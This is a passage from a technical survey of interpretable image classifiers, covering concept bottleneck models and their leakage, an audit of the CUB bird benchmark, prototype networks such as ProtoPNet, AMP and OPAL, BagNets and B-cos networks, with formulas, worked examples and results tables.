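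CLIP then scored how well every training image matched every remaining concept. Oikarinen and colleagues trained a linear layer on top of a frozen backbone to reproduce this pattern of scores. The training objective standardized and cubed both sets of scores before comparing them, so the images that matched a concept most strongly counted the most. The researchers dropped any concept that the layer could not reproduce well. Finally, they trained a linear class predictor with 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class, few enough for a person to read.

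The ImageNet model had 4,505 concepts and was 71.95% accurate, compared with 76.13% for the original ResNet-50. On CUB, accuracy was 74.31% against 76.70%. Once the team had saved the activations of CLIP and the backbone, training took under four hours on one GPU, so labelling and computing power were no longer serious obstacles.

The concept scores are only as good as CLIP's labels, though. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, distinguish random labelling errors from systematic ones. Random errors tend to average out in training. But if the labelling model adds the label "boat" whenever it detects water, the bottleneck learns a "boat" score that actually measures water.

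They tested this on computer-drawn shapes with known colours and textures, which formed 36 classes. After training each model, they replaced its class predictor with the correct rule for getting from true concepts to classes. If the concept scores measured the concepts they were named after, this rule should have predicted the classes correctly.

| Source of concept labels | Accuracy with the learned class predictor | Accuracy with the correct rule |
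|---|---|---|
| True labels with 25% random errors | 100% | 98% |
| DINOv3 | 100% | 78% |
| CLIP | 99% | 54% |
| Grounding DINO | 100% | 4% |

Guessing would give about 3%. With labels from Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from a text description, the scores were almost useless as concepts, yet the learned class predictor still got every class right. These errors are probably worse than they would be on photographs, because the labelling models had learned mostly from natural images. But the experiment shows that a model can be highly accurate even when its concept scores measure something other than the concepts they are named after.

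### The linearity problem

Label-free models have a more basic weakness. Their concept layer multiplies the backbone's features $h(x)$ by a matrix $W_c$, and their class predictor multiplies the result by another matrix, $W_f$. Two multiplications in a row are the same as one:

$$W_f\,W_c\,h(x)=W\,h(x),\qquad W=W_fW_c$$

The whole calculation after the backbone is therefore an ordinary linear classifier, whatever names the developer gives to the numbers in the middle.

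A small example shows how the class predictor can undo a meaningless concept layer. Suppose the backbone produces two features, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the right logit for a class is simply $h_1$. The "concepts" are two arbitrary mixtures, $p=h_1+h_2$ and $q=h_1-h_2$. The class predictor can give each a weight of 0.5:

$$0.5\,p+0.5\,q=h_1$$

It gets exactly the right logit, and a user would read that the class depends equally on $p$ and $q$.

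Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed the problem on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. When they replaced the concepts with random strings such as "hboxpfschan", linear models still reached over 85% accuracy, and terms from Roman law worked about as well.

The choice of concepts would matter if the list were short, because 20 concepts would lose most of the information in a backbone's 2,048 features. But Tapli and colleagues used 2,500 random strings, more than the number of features, so the class predictor had a good chance of recovering everything it needed. Schmalwasser and colleagues found the same effect on the CIFAR-100 photographs. As the number of random concepts grew, accuracy rose towards that of a network without a bottleneck, and meaningful concepts gave only slightly higher accuracy than the same number of random ones.

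Tapli and colleagues propose three repairs. The most direct is to put a ReLU between two linear layers in the concept predictor, so that their matrices no longer collapse into one. With this change, irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 points, but the model still reached about 60%, where random guessing would give 1%.

Their second proposal is to check the concept list before training. A vision-language model scores how well each concept matches an image, and a softmax turns the 100 highest scores into probabilities $p_j$. The entropy of these probabilities is

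$$H=-\sum_{j=1}^{100}p_j\log p_j$$

The entropy is low when a few concepts stand out and reaches its maximum of 4.61 when all 100 match equally well. On ImageNet100, the average was 3.66 for GPT-3's concepts, 4.50 for Roman law concepts and 4.57 for random strings. The gap was much smaller on CUB, where the average was 4.31 for the human-chosen bird attributes and 4.55 for random strings. The check can therefore compare lists for one dataset, but no single threshold separates good lists from bad ones across datasets.

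The ReLU lowers accuracy, so the third repair is meant to recover some of it through distillation, which trains one model to imitate another. The class predictor learns to match the logits of a linear classifier that uses the backbone's features directly. On ImageNet100, this raised accuracy from 82.27% to 85.47%, but the linear classifier reached 91.30%. The gap was wider on Places365, a set of scene photographs, where the class predictor reached 35.44% and the linear classifier 47.33%.

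The accuracy gap depends heavily on which vision-language model supplies the concept scores. On the same ResNet backbone, replacing SAIL with SigLIP raised the bottleneck's accuracy on ImageNet100 to 90.12%, about a point behind the linear classifier. Better concept scores could explain the improvement, but so could more leakage, and Tapli and colleagues acknowledge that distilled models still need to be tested for leakage.

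### An audit of the bird benchmark

CUB is the standard test for concept bottleneck models, and many papers report progress as higher species accuracy on it. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) investigates how much of that accuracy the concepts can explain.

In the original dataset, one online worker had judged the attributes of each photograph. Koh and colleagues first reduced the noise in these labels by majority vote, so if most photographs of a species had the label "black wing", every photograph of that species got it. The new labels agree with the original ones for only about 82% of the image-concept pairs. Some of the disagreements are workers' mistakes, and others arise because a bird's legs are out of sight or because males and females have different plumage.

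This changes how to interpret the 97% concept accuracy in Koh and colleagues' results. A model that judged attributes only by what was visible in each image would agree with the majority labels about 82% of the time. To reach 97%, a model has to recognize the species by some other means and fill in its typical attributes, so using those attributes to explain the species prediction is circular.

Saralajew and colleagues gave several classifiers only the original labels for each photograph, not the image itself. The best classifier identified the species 37.5% of the time, while widely used concept models exceed 70%. The 37.5% is not a strict ceiling, because the labels contain errors and yes-or-no labels omit details such as exact beak length. But the difference is large enough to need an explanation.

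Some concept bottleneck models get part of their accuracy from information that bypasses their concept scores. A concept embedding model, for example, represents each concept by a vector but shows the user only a single score computed from that vector. One such model, trained on the original labels, was 67.5% accurate. A new linear classifier that used only the visible scores reached 52.2%, because the rest of the information was in the vectors, which the user could not read.

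The audit also found that the concept scores carried a lot of information about the species. To find its source, the team compared a ResNet-50 with BagNets, networks whose features each depend on only one small patch of the photograph. They trained these models on the majority labels, without any class loss, and then fitted a linear classifier to the concept scores.

| Area each feature depends on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from concept scores |
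|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image (ResNet-50) | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 by 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 by 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 by 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Restricting the features to 33-pixel patches lowered species accuracy to roughly what the true attributes support. Most of the extra information therefore seems to come from outside the patch that shows the attribute. Saralajew and colleagues do not treat this as an exact measurement, because a BagNet also differs from a ResNet in other ways. Some of the lost information was also legitimate, since nobody can judge a bird's shape from a tiny patch.

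Adding the class loss to the 33-pixel model raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered concept accuracy from 90% to 71%. Joint training can make the scores more useful for predicting the class but less accurate as measures of the concepts.

### Hiding the evidence for a concept

Even a concept score based on a small patch can come from the wrong part of the image. In the 33-pixel model, each concept score comes from a single patch, so the team could check whether that patch was near the right part of the bird. It was for 80% of the head concepts but only 18% of the body concepts. The model often scored body, wing and tail concepts from patches on the head, which is the best clue to the species. Training on the original labels for each photograph made the results more balanced, at 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

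The team then blurred the relevant part of the bird and recorded how much the concept score fell. In the 33-pixel model, whose scores run from −1 to 1, the average fall was 0.437, 0.355 more than when they blurred a random area. Most of this effect came from the head. Blurring the head lowered the scores for head concepts by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered the scores for their concepts by only 0.135.

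The concept embedding model scores each concept from 0 to 1. Blurring the relevant part lowered the concept's score by only 0.034, which was 0.017 more than blurring a random area did, yet it changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. A user watching the concept scores would hardly have noticed that the blurred part affected the prediction.

These results also cast doubt on correcting concept scores by hand. If the score for "brown wing" depends on the head, a user who looks at the wing and corrects the score puts information about the wing into an input that normally carries information about the head. Saralajew and colleagues did not test corrections directly, so how often this causes mistakes on CUB is still unknown.

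### The defence of leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because concept lists are rarely complete. If a list for classifying animals leaves out "scales", no model that uses only the listed concepts can reliably recognize a reptile. The developer has to accept lower accuracy or let the model use other information from the image.

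The proposal is to let it through in a controlled way. A hybrid model gives the class predictor the concept scores and a set of extra, unnamed activations $r(x)$. Training adds a loss for the case in which someone has corrected every concept:

$$L_{\text{int}}=L_Y\big(f(c,\,r(x)),\,y\big)$$

Since the class predictor gets the true concepts $c$ here, the extra activations only have to supply what the concepts leave out. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if both the extra activations contain all the class information that the concepts lack and the information about each concept stays in the score that a correction changes.

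In a test on CUB with only 22 of the 112 concepts, an independent model without extra activations was 47.61% accurate. A hybrid with 500 extra activations reached 73.31%, predicted the concepts about as well, and improved when Espinosa Zarlenga corrected its concept predictions. The two models also seemed to use the concepts similarly. For each species, their five largest weights had an average of 4.3 concepts in common, compared with 4.5 for two independent models that differed only in random seed. For a hybrid trained without the extra loss, the average was 2.0.

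This is good evidence that a model can leak and still respond well to corrections, but it is less convincing as a defence of the model's explanations. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that every model with an incomplete concept list gives only partial explanations, whether it leaks or not. But without leakage, a model's concept scores fully account for its prediction, even if the prediction is worse. In the hybrid, 26 points of accuracy depend on 500 numbers that nobody can interpret, and those numbers could encode a hospital tag. Espinosa Zarlenga sets shortcuts aside as a general problem of deep learning, but someone who chose a concept bottleneck to rule out a shortcut cannot set them aside.

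A later paper co-written by Espinosa Zarlenga, *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), found a gap in the argument about corrections. It proved that corrections can do arbitrarily large harm even when a model meets the second condition exactly and comes arbitrarily close to meeting the first. It also pointed out that $L_{\text{int}}$ covers only the case in which the user corrects every concept, though a real user will probably correct just a few.

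Correcting only some of the concepts can make the model's prediction worse, even without leakage. In the two-concept bird classifier, suppose a bird of class A has a hooked beak and a red wing, and the model underestimates both.

| Scores | Beak | Wing | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| After correcting the wing | 0.2 | 1 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| After correcting both | 1 | 1 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

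The model was right at first because its two errors offset each other. Correcting only the wing makes it wrong.

Verghese and colleagues want every additional correction to help, or at least do no harm. If $R_S$ is the average class loss after correcting the concepts in a set $S$, this means

$$R_{S\cup\{i\}}\le R_S$$

for every set $S$ and every further concept $i$. They added a loss that penalizes violations along sequences of corrections. Together with $L_{\text{int}}$, it made harmful partial corrections much rarer and milder while preserving accuracy. Since the condition is about averages, a correction can still hurt on a particular image.

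### Checks to run

A simple check on a label-free model is to retrain it with its concepts replaced by the same number of random strings. If accuracy hardly changes, that accuracy is no evidence that the original concepts matter. A model with human concept labels can be checked with the one-concept test of Margeloiu and colleagues. If a model with a single concept clearly beats a classifier given that concept's true value, its concept score is leaking other information. Training a classifier on the true concept labels alone, as in the CUB audit, shows how much accuracy the concepts can support.

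Developers who have trained several models with the same concepts can swap the models' class predictors. According to *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), a large drop in accuracy after the swap suggests that each class predictor had adapted to an encoding specific to its own model's concept scores.

Occlusion tests whether a concept score depends on the right evidence. A developer can blur the wing in a few hundred photographs and, in copies of them, blur an area of the same size elsewhere. If the score for "red wing" falls from 0.9 to 0.3 when the wing is blurred but only to 0.85 when the other area is, the score probably depends on the wing. If the score stays near 0.9 in both cases but blurring the wing often changes the predicted species, the model is using the wing in a way that its concept scores do not reflect. To test for a suspected shortcut,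 such as a hospital tag, the developer can paste the tag into images without one and see which concept scores change. In a hybrid model, the predicted class may change even if no concept score does.

A test of corrections should match how people will make them. It needs concept labels for each test image, not majority labels for each class, and should change only visible concepts. The tester corrects one concept, then two, then more, in several random orders, and records the accuracy after each step. Average accuracy can rise even when some corrections do harm, so the tester should also count how often a single true correction turns a right answer into a wrong one. If that happens in 8% of images and the reverse happens in 10%, accuracy rises by two points, but a radiologist who corrects a finding has little reason to trust the new answer more than the old one.

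## Training a classifier that compares image parts with prototypes

A prototype network needs only class labels, without the list of named concepts that a concept bottleneck model requires. It learns parts of objects and displays them as pictures. Most prototype networks are variations on ProtoPNet, the design Chen and colleagues used for their bird classifier.

### From image patches to class scores

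ProtoPNet starts with an ordinary backbone, such as the convolutional layers of ResNet-34, and adds two small layers that set the number of channels. For a 224-by-224-pixel image, these layers output a 7-by-7 grid with a vector of 128, 256 or 512 features in each cell. The model also has ten prototypes for each class, or 2,000 for the 200 bird species in CUB. Each prototype is a vector of the same length as the one in each cell.

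For every prototype $p$ and every cell with features $z$, the model computes the squared distance $d^2$ and turns it into a similarity:

$$s=\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon},\qquad d^2=\lVert z-p\rVert^2$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the score finite when the two vectors are identical. With $\varepsilon=0.0001$, an exact match gives 9.21, a squared distance of 0.1 gives log(1.1/0.1001), or about 2.40, and a squared distance of 2 gives about 0.41.

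The model keeps only the highest of a prototype's 49 similarities, which measures how strongly that part appears anywhere in the image. The final layer multiplies these scores by weights and adds them up. At first, each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. Suppose there are two species with one prototype each, and the best squared distances in a photograph are 0.1 for species A and 2 for species B:

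$$S_A=2.40-0.5\times 0.41\approx 2.2,\qquad S_B=0.41-0.5\times 2.40\approx -0.8$$

The model predicts A. For a real photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, Chen and colleagues report similarity scores of 6.499 between the bird's head and a prototype head, and 4.392 between its wing and a prototype wing.

### Training the prototypes

Training first adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together, with the final weights fixed. The loss has three parts:

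$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\frac{\lambda_1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{p\in P_{y_i}}\min_{z}\lVert z-p\rVert^2-\frac{\lambda_2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{p\notin P_{y_i}}\min_{z}\lVert z-p\rVert^2$$

Here $P_{y_i}$ is the set of prototypes for the true class of image $i$, and $z$ ranges over that image's cells. The clustering term, with weight $\lambda_1$, is low when some patch of each image lies close to a prototype of its own class. The separation term, with weight $\lambda_2$, pushes the image's patches away from the prototypes of other classes. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021), Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues reused the original settings, which weight clustering at 0.8 and separation at 0.08. With those weights, if an image's smallest squared distance is 0.1 to a prototype of its own class and 2 to a prototype of any other class, the two terms add 0.08 − 0.16 = −0.08 to the loss.

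At this stage a prototype is just a point in feature space, and no real image part need have those features. The next step, called projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from the training images of its class:

$$p\leftarrow \arg\min_{z\in Z_k}\lVert z-p\rVert$$

$Z_k$ contains every patch vector from class $k$. After projection, the picture a user sees for a prototype comes from the training patch whose features the model uses for comparison.

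Chen and colleagues proved that projection leaves a correct prediction unchanged if the prototypes move only a little and the two highest logits are far enough apart. The guarantee covers few predictions in practice. With ten prototypes per class, it requires a gap of about 13.9, so the right class must already be about a million times as probable as the runner-up. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, list several later models that skip projection, usually because skipping it improves accuracy. The prototypes in these models no longer correspond directly to training patches.

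The last stage adjusts only the final weights, with a penalty that pushes the negative ones towards zero. This discourages the model from choosing one species merely because the bird does not resemble another.

On cropped CUB photographs, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 points less accurate than an ordinary network with the same backbone. With the two VGG backbones it was 1.5 and 2.9 points more accurate. Adding the logits of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but a user then has 30 prototypes per species to examine.

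Prototypes have an advantage over saliency maps for finding unknown shortcuts, because a user can look through all of them before the model classifies anything. In the invented tumour classifier, a prototype showing the hospital's metal tag would stand out even to someone who had never suspected the tag. Chen and colleagues also remove prototypes whose nearest training patches come from several classes, since these usually show background. That step would probably keep the tag prototype, because most of its nearest patches would come from malignant scans.

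### Similar features need not look alike

The explanation "this looks like that" assumes that patches with similar features also look similar to a person. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this in both directions, using ProtoPNets trained on CUB.

They first looked for tiny changes to a photograph that would move a prototype's best match to a different part of the image. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head at first matched the head in the photograph. After a change too small to see, it matched the stomach even more strongly, and the model still predicted the right species. They could move the match of at least one of the five most similar prototypes in 99.5% of 200 test images with ResNet-18 and 93.0% with ResNet-34.

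Adversarial training reduced these rates to 34% and 27%, but it also lowered accuracy from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%. The attack alone is limited evidence against prototypes, since ordinary networks are vulnerable to similar attacks, but it shows that comparing patches gives no protection.

In the other, more realistic experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues applied heavy JPEG compression, which people barely notice in these photographs, to the training images of 100 of the 200 species. They then tested the models twice, once with the same species compressed and once with no compression.

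| Backbone | Accuracy, same species compressed | Accuracy, no compression | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% | 35.4 points |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% | 36.0 points |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% | 31.5 points |

Half the species have identical images in both tests, so the whole drop comes from the other half. If the species have about equal numbers of test images, accuracy on the affected species fell by roughly 63 to 72 points. The models had learned to use compression as a shortcut, as an ordinary network might, but the explanations still showed one bird part matching another and gave no sign that compression mattered. Similarly, if a hospital's scanner adds a characteristic texture to its images, a model could rely on that texture and still produce equally reassuring explanations.

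Compressing randomly chosen training images from every species greatly reduced the problem. Accuracy was then between 74% and 78% on both versions of the test set, although the similarity scores still changed somewhat with compression. This remedy requires the developer to know which artefact to vary. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) instead adds an explanation to each learned prototype, since a pair of matching pictures does not show which property they share.

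### Evidence outside the box

ProtoPNet shows where a match occurred by enlarging the 7-by-7 grid of similarities to the size of the image and drawing a box around the highest 5% of values. As in a Grad-CAM map, each cell also depends on pixels outside the area it covers. Carmichael and colleagues calculated that in most of the backbones used for prototype networks, every cell depends on the entire image. The lowest figure was about 70% of the image, for VGG-19. A box around a bird's beak may therefore mark a match that also depends on its wings or the branch beneath it.

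A cell can depend only slightly on a distant pixel, so the size of the area does not show how misleading the box is. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* by altering only pixels outside the box to try to weaken the match inside it. They tested ProtoPNet and three successors: TesNet, which scores a match by projecting patch features onto a prototype instead of measuring distance; ProtoPool, which lets classes share prototypes; and ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree.

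They also tried to fix this by covering random rectangles of the training images with grey or noise and, for every model here except TesNet, adding a loss that compares two similarity maps. One map comes from the whole image and the other from the same image with everything outside the matched region blacked out. The table shows how much the match weakened and how far the box moved, from 0% (the same box) to 100% (no overlap).

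| Model | Fall in similarity, ordinary training | Fall in similarity, with remedy | Box movement, ordinary training | Box movement, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 1.7% | 24.0% | 8.5% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 0.1% | 16.0% | 9.0% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 8.4% | 31.8% | 30.0% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 1.7% | 27.7% | 20.7% |

Under this attack, ProtoPNet's accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2% with ordinary training, but only from 76.5% to 74.0% with the remedy. The remedy's extra loss term makes training take about 40% longer. The attack searches for harmful changes, so its results overstate the effect of ordinary background variation. Even so, ProtoPNet kept more than three-quarters of its similarity on average, which suggests that the box usually contains much, but not all, of the evidence.

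Carmichael and colleagues changed the architecture instead. Their PixPNet limits how much of the image each cell can depend on, as the BagNets in the CUB audit do, and marks exactly that area. They report accuracy competitive with that of other prototype networks. With this limit, no single prototype can represent a cue larger than its patch, such as a bird's overall shape.

A developer who wants to keep an existing prototype network can draw better maps with prototypical relevance propagation (PRP), which applies relevance propagation to one prototype's similarity score instead of a class score. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) found that PRP and SmoothGrad were both more faithful than enlarged similarity grids. The original boxes for a ProtoTree sometimes missed the bird, which made the model appear to rely on the background.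 With PRP, only one prototype, or 0.5% of the total, was irrelevant to the bird. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) chose PRP for similar reasons.

PRP is itself a post-hoc saliency method, so its maps need the same tests as any other heatmap. The model computes the similarity scores and the final sum itself, but a separate method produces the picture of where a match came from.

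### When prototypes become copies of each other

ProtoPNet's loss separates prototypes of different classes but not prototypes of the same class, so all ten prototypes for a species can end up matching its head. The explanation then lists the same evidence ten times. Researchers call this prototype collapse.

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, attribute the similarity between a class's prototypes to neural collapse, the tendency of each class's features to shrink towards a single point late in training. This happens because the classification loss rewards differences between classes but not within them. The prototypes move towards the same point as the features, and penalties for similar prototypes may not be strong enough to prevent this.

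Their method, adaptive manifold prototypes (AMP), makes it impossible for two prototypes of a class to coincide. The prototypes $u_{c,1},\dots,u_{c,K}$ must have length 1 and be perpendicular to one another, and training restores this condition after every update. The logit is

$$S_c=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_{c,k}\max_{h,w}\left(u_{c,k}^{\top}f_{h,w}\right)^2$$

where $f_{h,w}$ is the feature vector in row $h$ and column $w$, and $\sigma_{c,k}$ is a learned weight that cannot be negative. A penalty drives some weights to exactly zero, so a class can use fewer prototypes than the ten it starts with.

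Perpendicular prototypes can still highlight the same place. For example, the prototypes (1, 0) and (0, 1) both score 1 on a cell with features (1, 1). AMP therefore adds one loss that rewards concentrated heatmaps and another that penalizes overlap between the heatmaps of a class.

With ResNet-50, AMP was 88.4% accurate on CUB, compared with 85.1% for the ordinary network and 84.0% for ProtoPNet. Removing the perpendicularity constraint lowered AMP's accuracy to 85.2%. It also lowered consistency, which measures whether a prototype matches the same body part across images, from 76.8 to 65.0 out of 100.

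These results are good evidence that the constraint helps, but weaker evidence for the neural-collapse explanation. If every patch of a species had the same features, no set of prototypes could distinguish its head from its wing, so the shrinking must be incomplete for AMP to find different parts. AMP also displays the training patch that best matches each prototype, but doesn't replace the prototype with that patch's features, so the picture only illustrates what the model uses.

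### OPAL and fixed prototypes

*OPAL* (orthonormal prototype alignment learning; Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses fixed prototypes instead of learning them. It gives each class five output channels of its own, which serve as the prototypes, and trains the backbone to use them. Training has one stage and uses only the classification loss, without clustering, separation or projection.

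At each cell of the grid, a softmax over all the channels makes them compete, so two channels cannot both be strong in the same place. OPAL then takes the highest value of each channel over the grid and scales the resulting list to length 1, giving a vector $z$. Each class has a fixed target $a_c$ with equal values in its own channels and zeros elsewhere, and the logit is

$$S_c=-\lVert z-a_c\rVert$$

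Suppose there are two classes with two channels each. The target for class A is (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0). An image with $z=(0.7, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1)$ lies 0.14 from that target, while one with $z=(1, 0, 0, 0)$ lies 0.77 away. Images that match both of A's prototypes therefore tend to lie closer to the target than images that match only one.

The softmax competition makes prototypes of the same class much less likely to match in the same place. Carretero and colleagues used a score that is 0% if all five prototypes of a class peak in different cells and 100% if they all peak in the same one. Across five datasets, the average score was between 72.1% and 93.6% without the softmax and between 0.1% and 4.9% with it.

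Different cells can still lie on the same part of a bird, so consistency is a more informative test. OPAL's consistency score on CUB was 50.5, compared with 28.3 for ProtoPNet and 71.2 for LucidPPN, which relies on a separate model to find object parts. These scores depend heavily on the set-up. Jia, Wang and colleagues report 56.0 for ProtoPNet, about twice the figure in the OPAL paper, so AMP's score of 76.8 does not show that AMP is better than OPAL.

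The older objections still apply to OPAL. A fixed channel can respond to compression artefacts just as a learned prototype can. The displayed patch also may not contain all the evidence behind a channel's contribution, although Carretero and colleagues describe it as the exact evidence. They locate the patch by rescaling the position of a grid cell, and the cell can depend on pixels outside the patch.

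### Accuracy on birds, cars, pets, dogs and flowers

Carretero and colleagues compared OPAL with ordinary networks on nine backbones and five datasets. OPAL matched or beat the ordinary network in 39 of the 45 pairs, with an average gain of 2.94 points. Its largest loss was 1.0 point. The average hides large differences between datasets:

| Dataset | Number of classes | Average gain over nine backbones |
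|---|---|---|
| Car models | 196 | 7.6 points |
| Bird species | 200 | 4.5 points |
| Pet breeds | 37 | 1.1 points |
| Dog breeds | 120 | 1.1 points |
| Flowers | 102 | 0.4 points |

Some of the larger gains may come from weak comparison networks. The ordinary ResNet-50 was only 72.6% accurate on cropped birds, and OPAL raised this to 80.8%. Chen and colleagues had already reached 82.3% on cropped birds with an ordinary ResNet-34, a smaller network. The OPAL experiments used the same training recipe for every network, which is fair in one sense but may suit some networks badly.

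The gain is also weak evidence for the value of comparing parts. With the ConvNeXt-Tiny backbone, OPAL's average accuracy gain over the five datasets was 1.56 points. A version that kept the fixed class targets but replaced the softmax and the maximum with averaging still gained 1.28 points. On CUB, its consistency was 40.3, compared with 50.5 for the full OPAL. The fixed targets account for most of the extra accuracy, and the competition between parts mainly improves the explanations.

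These datasets suit prototype networks unusually well. A typical image has one main object, and Carretero and colleagues cropped the bird and dog images to a box around the animal. The classes within a dataset mostly share the same parts and differ in details such as a beak or a headlight. Good results here show that a prototype network can be accurate when local details distinguish the classes, but they provide little evidence about street scenes with many objects or diseases that change the texture of a whole organ. Performance on one of these five datasets may not even carry over to another. ProtoTree was 82.2% accurate on birds but only 58.9% on dogs and 17.5% on flowers.

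Carretero and colleagues also tested OPAL on broader tasks with ConvNeXt-Tiny. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, OPAL was 76.1% accurate, compared with 76.7% for the ordinary network. It was more accurate than the ordinary network by 2.8 points on a texture dataset and by 2.3 points on a dataset of 397 kinds of scene. OPAL can therefore classify at this scale with little or no loss of accuracy, although the ImageNet result is less impressive because the backbone was pretrained on ImageNet.

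It is harder to establish whether OPAL's prototypes remain meaningful at that scale, because the consistency test needs images with labelled parts, and CUB is the only one of the five main datasets that has them. OPAL also gives every class the same number of prototypes and cannot share them between classes, so 1,000 classes require 5,000 separate prototypes, even for parts such as wheels that many classes have in common.

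## Building a network whose output is an exact sum of pixel contributions

A prototype network adds up similarity scores that readers can inspect, but it needs a separate saliency method to show which pixels produced each score. Some networks avoid this by making the whole calculation, from pixels to logit, a sum that can be split up by position. BagNets do so by limiting how much of the image each feature can depend on, while B-cos networks change the operation inside every layer.

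### BagNets

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, modified ResNet-50 so that each cell of its last grid depends on one small square patch of the image. They did this mainly by replacing most of its 3-by-3 filters with 1-by-1 filters, which do not combine neighbouring cells. The patches overlap and are 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide, depending on the model. A linear classifier gives each patch $p$ a score $e_c(p)$ for every class $c$, and the logit is the average over all $n$ patches:

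$$S_c=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n}e_c(p)$$

BagNet uses the same arithmetic as CAM, but each of its cells depends only on its own patch, whereas a CAM cell can depend on most of the image. Suppose four separate patches score 8, 4, 0 and 0 for "bicycle", so the logit, which is their average, is 3. If someone repaints the first patch so that it scores 0, the logit falls from 3 to 1, and the drop would be the same whatever the other patches contained. As long as changes to an image are further apart than the width of a patch, their effects on the logit add up exactly.

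With 33-pixel patches, the right class was among the network's five best guesses for 87.6% of ImageNet images. With 17-pixel patches, the figure was 80.5%, about the level of AlexNet, a network from 2012. VGG-16 reached 90.1%. BagNets process about 155 images per second, compared with 570 for ResNet-50, because they keep larger grids.

The limit also means that a BagNet cannot use the arrangement of parts. Brendel and Bethge point out that five loose wheels would count as stronger evidence for a bicycle than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle. Ignoring arrangement lowers accuracy less than one might expect, perhaps because ordinary networks also rely heavily on local detail. VGG-16 still reached 79.4% accuracy on images whose textures the researchers had scrambled, which made many objects hard for people to recognize.

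Small patches make some shortcuts easy to see. When Brendel and Bethge collected the patches with the most evidence for "tench", a large fish, many showed fingers against a greenish background, because people photograph the fish holding it up. Typewriter keys often counted as evidence for a handheld computer. A Grad-CAM map could have highlighted the hands too, but its values there would also have depended on the fish nearby.

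### The B-cos unit

Böhle and colleagues wanted an exact sum without giving up context. An ordinary unit in a network multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the products. The result depends on the length of the input vector $x$, the length of the weight vector $w$, and the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. A B-cos unit scales the weights to length 1, written $\hat w$, and multiplies the usual result by a power of the cosine:

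$$\text{B-cos}(x;w)=\hat w^{\top}x\;\,|\cos(x,\hat w)|^{B-1}$$

When the input and weights both have length 1, a linear unit outputs the cosine of the angle between them, for example 0.9 for a good match and 0.3 for a worse one. With $B=2$, the B-cos unit outputs 0.81 and 0.09 for the same two inputs, so the better match produces nine times the output of the worse one instead of three times. With $B=1$, the unit is linear.

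In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) tried a range of values of $B$ on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell from 93.8% at $B=1.25$ to 92.4% at $B=2.5$, while the maps became better at locating the evidence for a class. $B=2$ has become the usual choice.

### One matrix for each image

Once the image is fixed, every cosine in the network is just a number. A B-cos layer therefore multiplies its input by a matrix $\tilde W$ whose rows are the unit-length weights, each scaled by its own $|\cos|^{B-1}$. Multiplying the matrices of all $L$ layers together gives a single matrix for the whole network:

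$$f(x)=\tilde W_L\cdots\tilde W_2\,\tilde W_1\,x=W(x)\,x$$

Each row of $W(x)$ belongs to one class and holds a weight for every colour value of every pixel. A pixel's contribution to that class's logit is the sum of its colour values, each multiplied by its weight.

For example, take an image with two pixels, $x=(0.6,\,0.8)$, and $B=2$. The first layer has two units with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their cosines with the image are 0.6 and 0.8 and their outputs are 0.36 and 0.64. A final unit with weights (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of 0.991 with those outputs. Its result is 0.728 × 0.991 = 0.722. Multiplying the scaled weights through both layers gives

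$$W(x)=(0.357,\;0.635),\qquad 0.357\times0.6+0.635\times0.8=0.214+0.508=0.722$$

The first pixel contributes 0.214 and the second 0.508. For a real network, software computes the pixel contributions with one backward pass that treats the cosine factors as constants.

As with gradient times input, a black pixel encoded as three zeros could never contribute to the sum, so Böhle and colleagues give each pixel six values: red, green and blue, and one minus each of them. They also remove all bias terms, the constants that ordinary layers add to their results, because a constant would add to the logit without belonging to any pixel. When they left biases in small CIFAR-10 networks, the biases made up most of the difference between the two highest logits in some of the networks.

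### Why a ReLU network's matrix is hard to read

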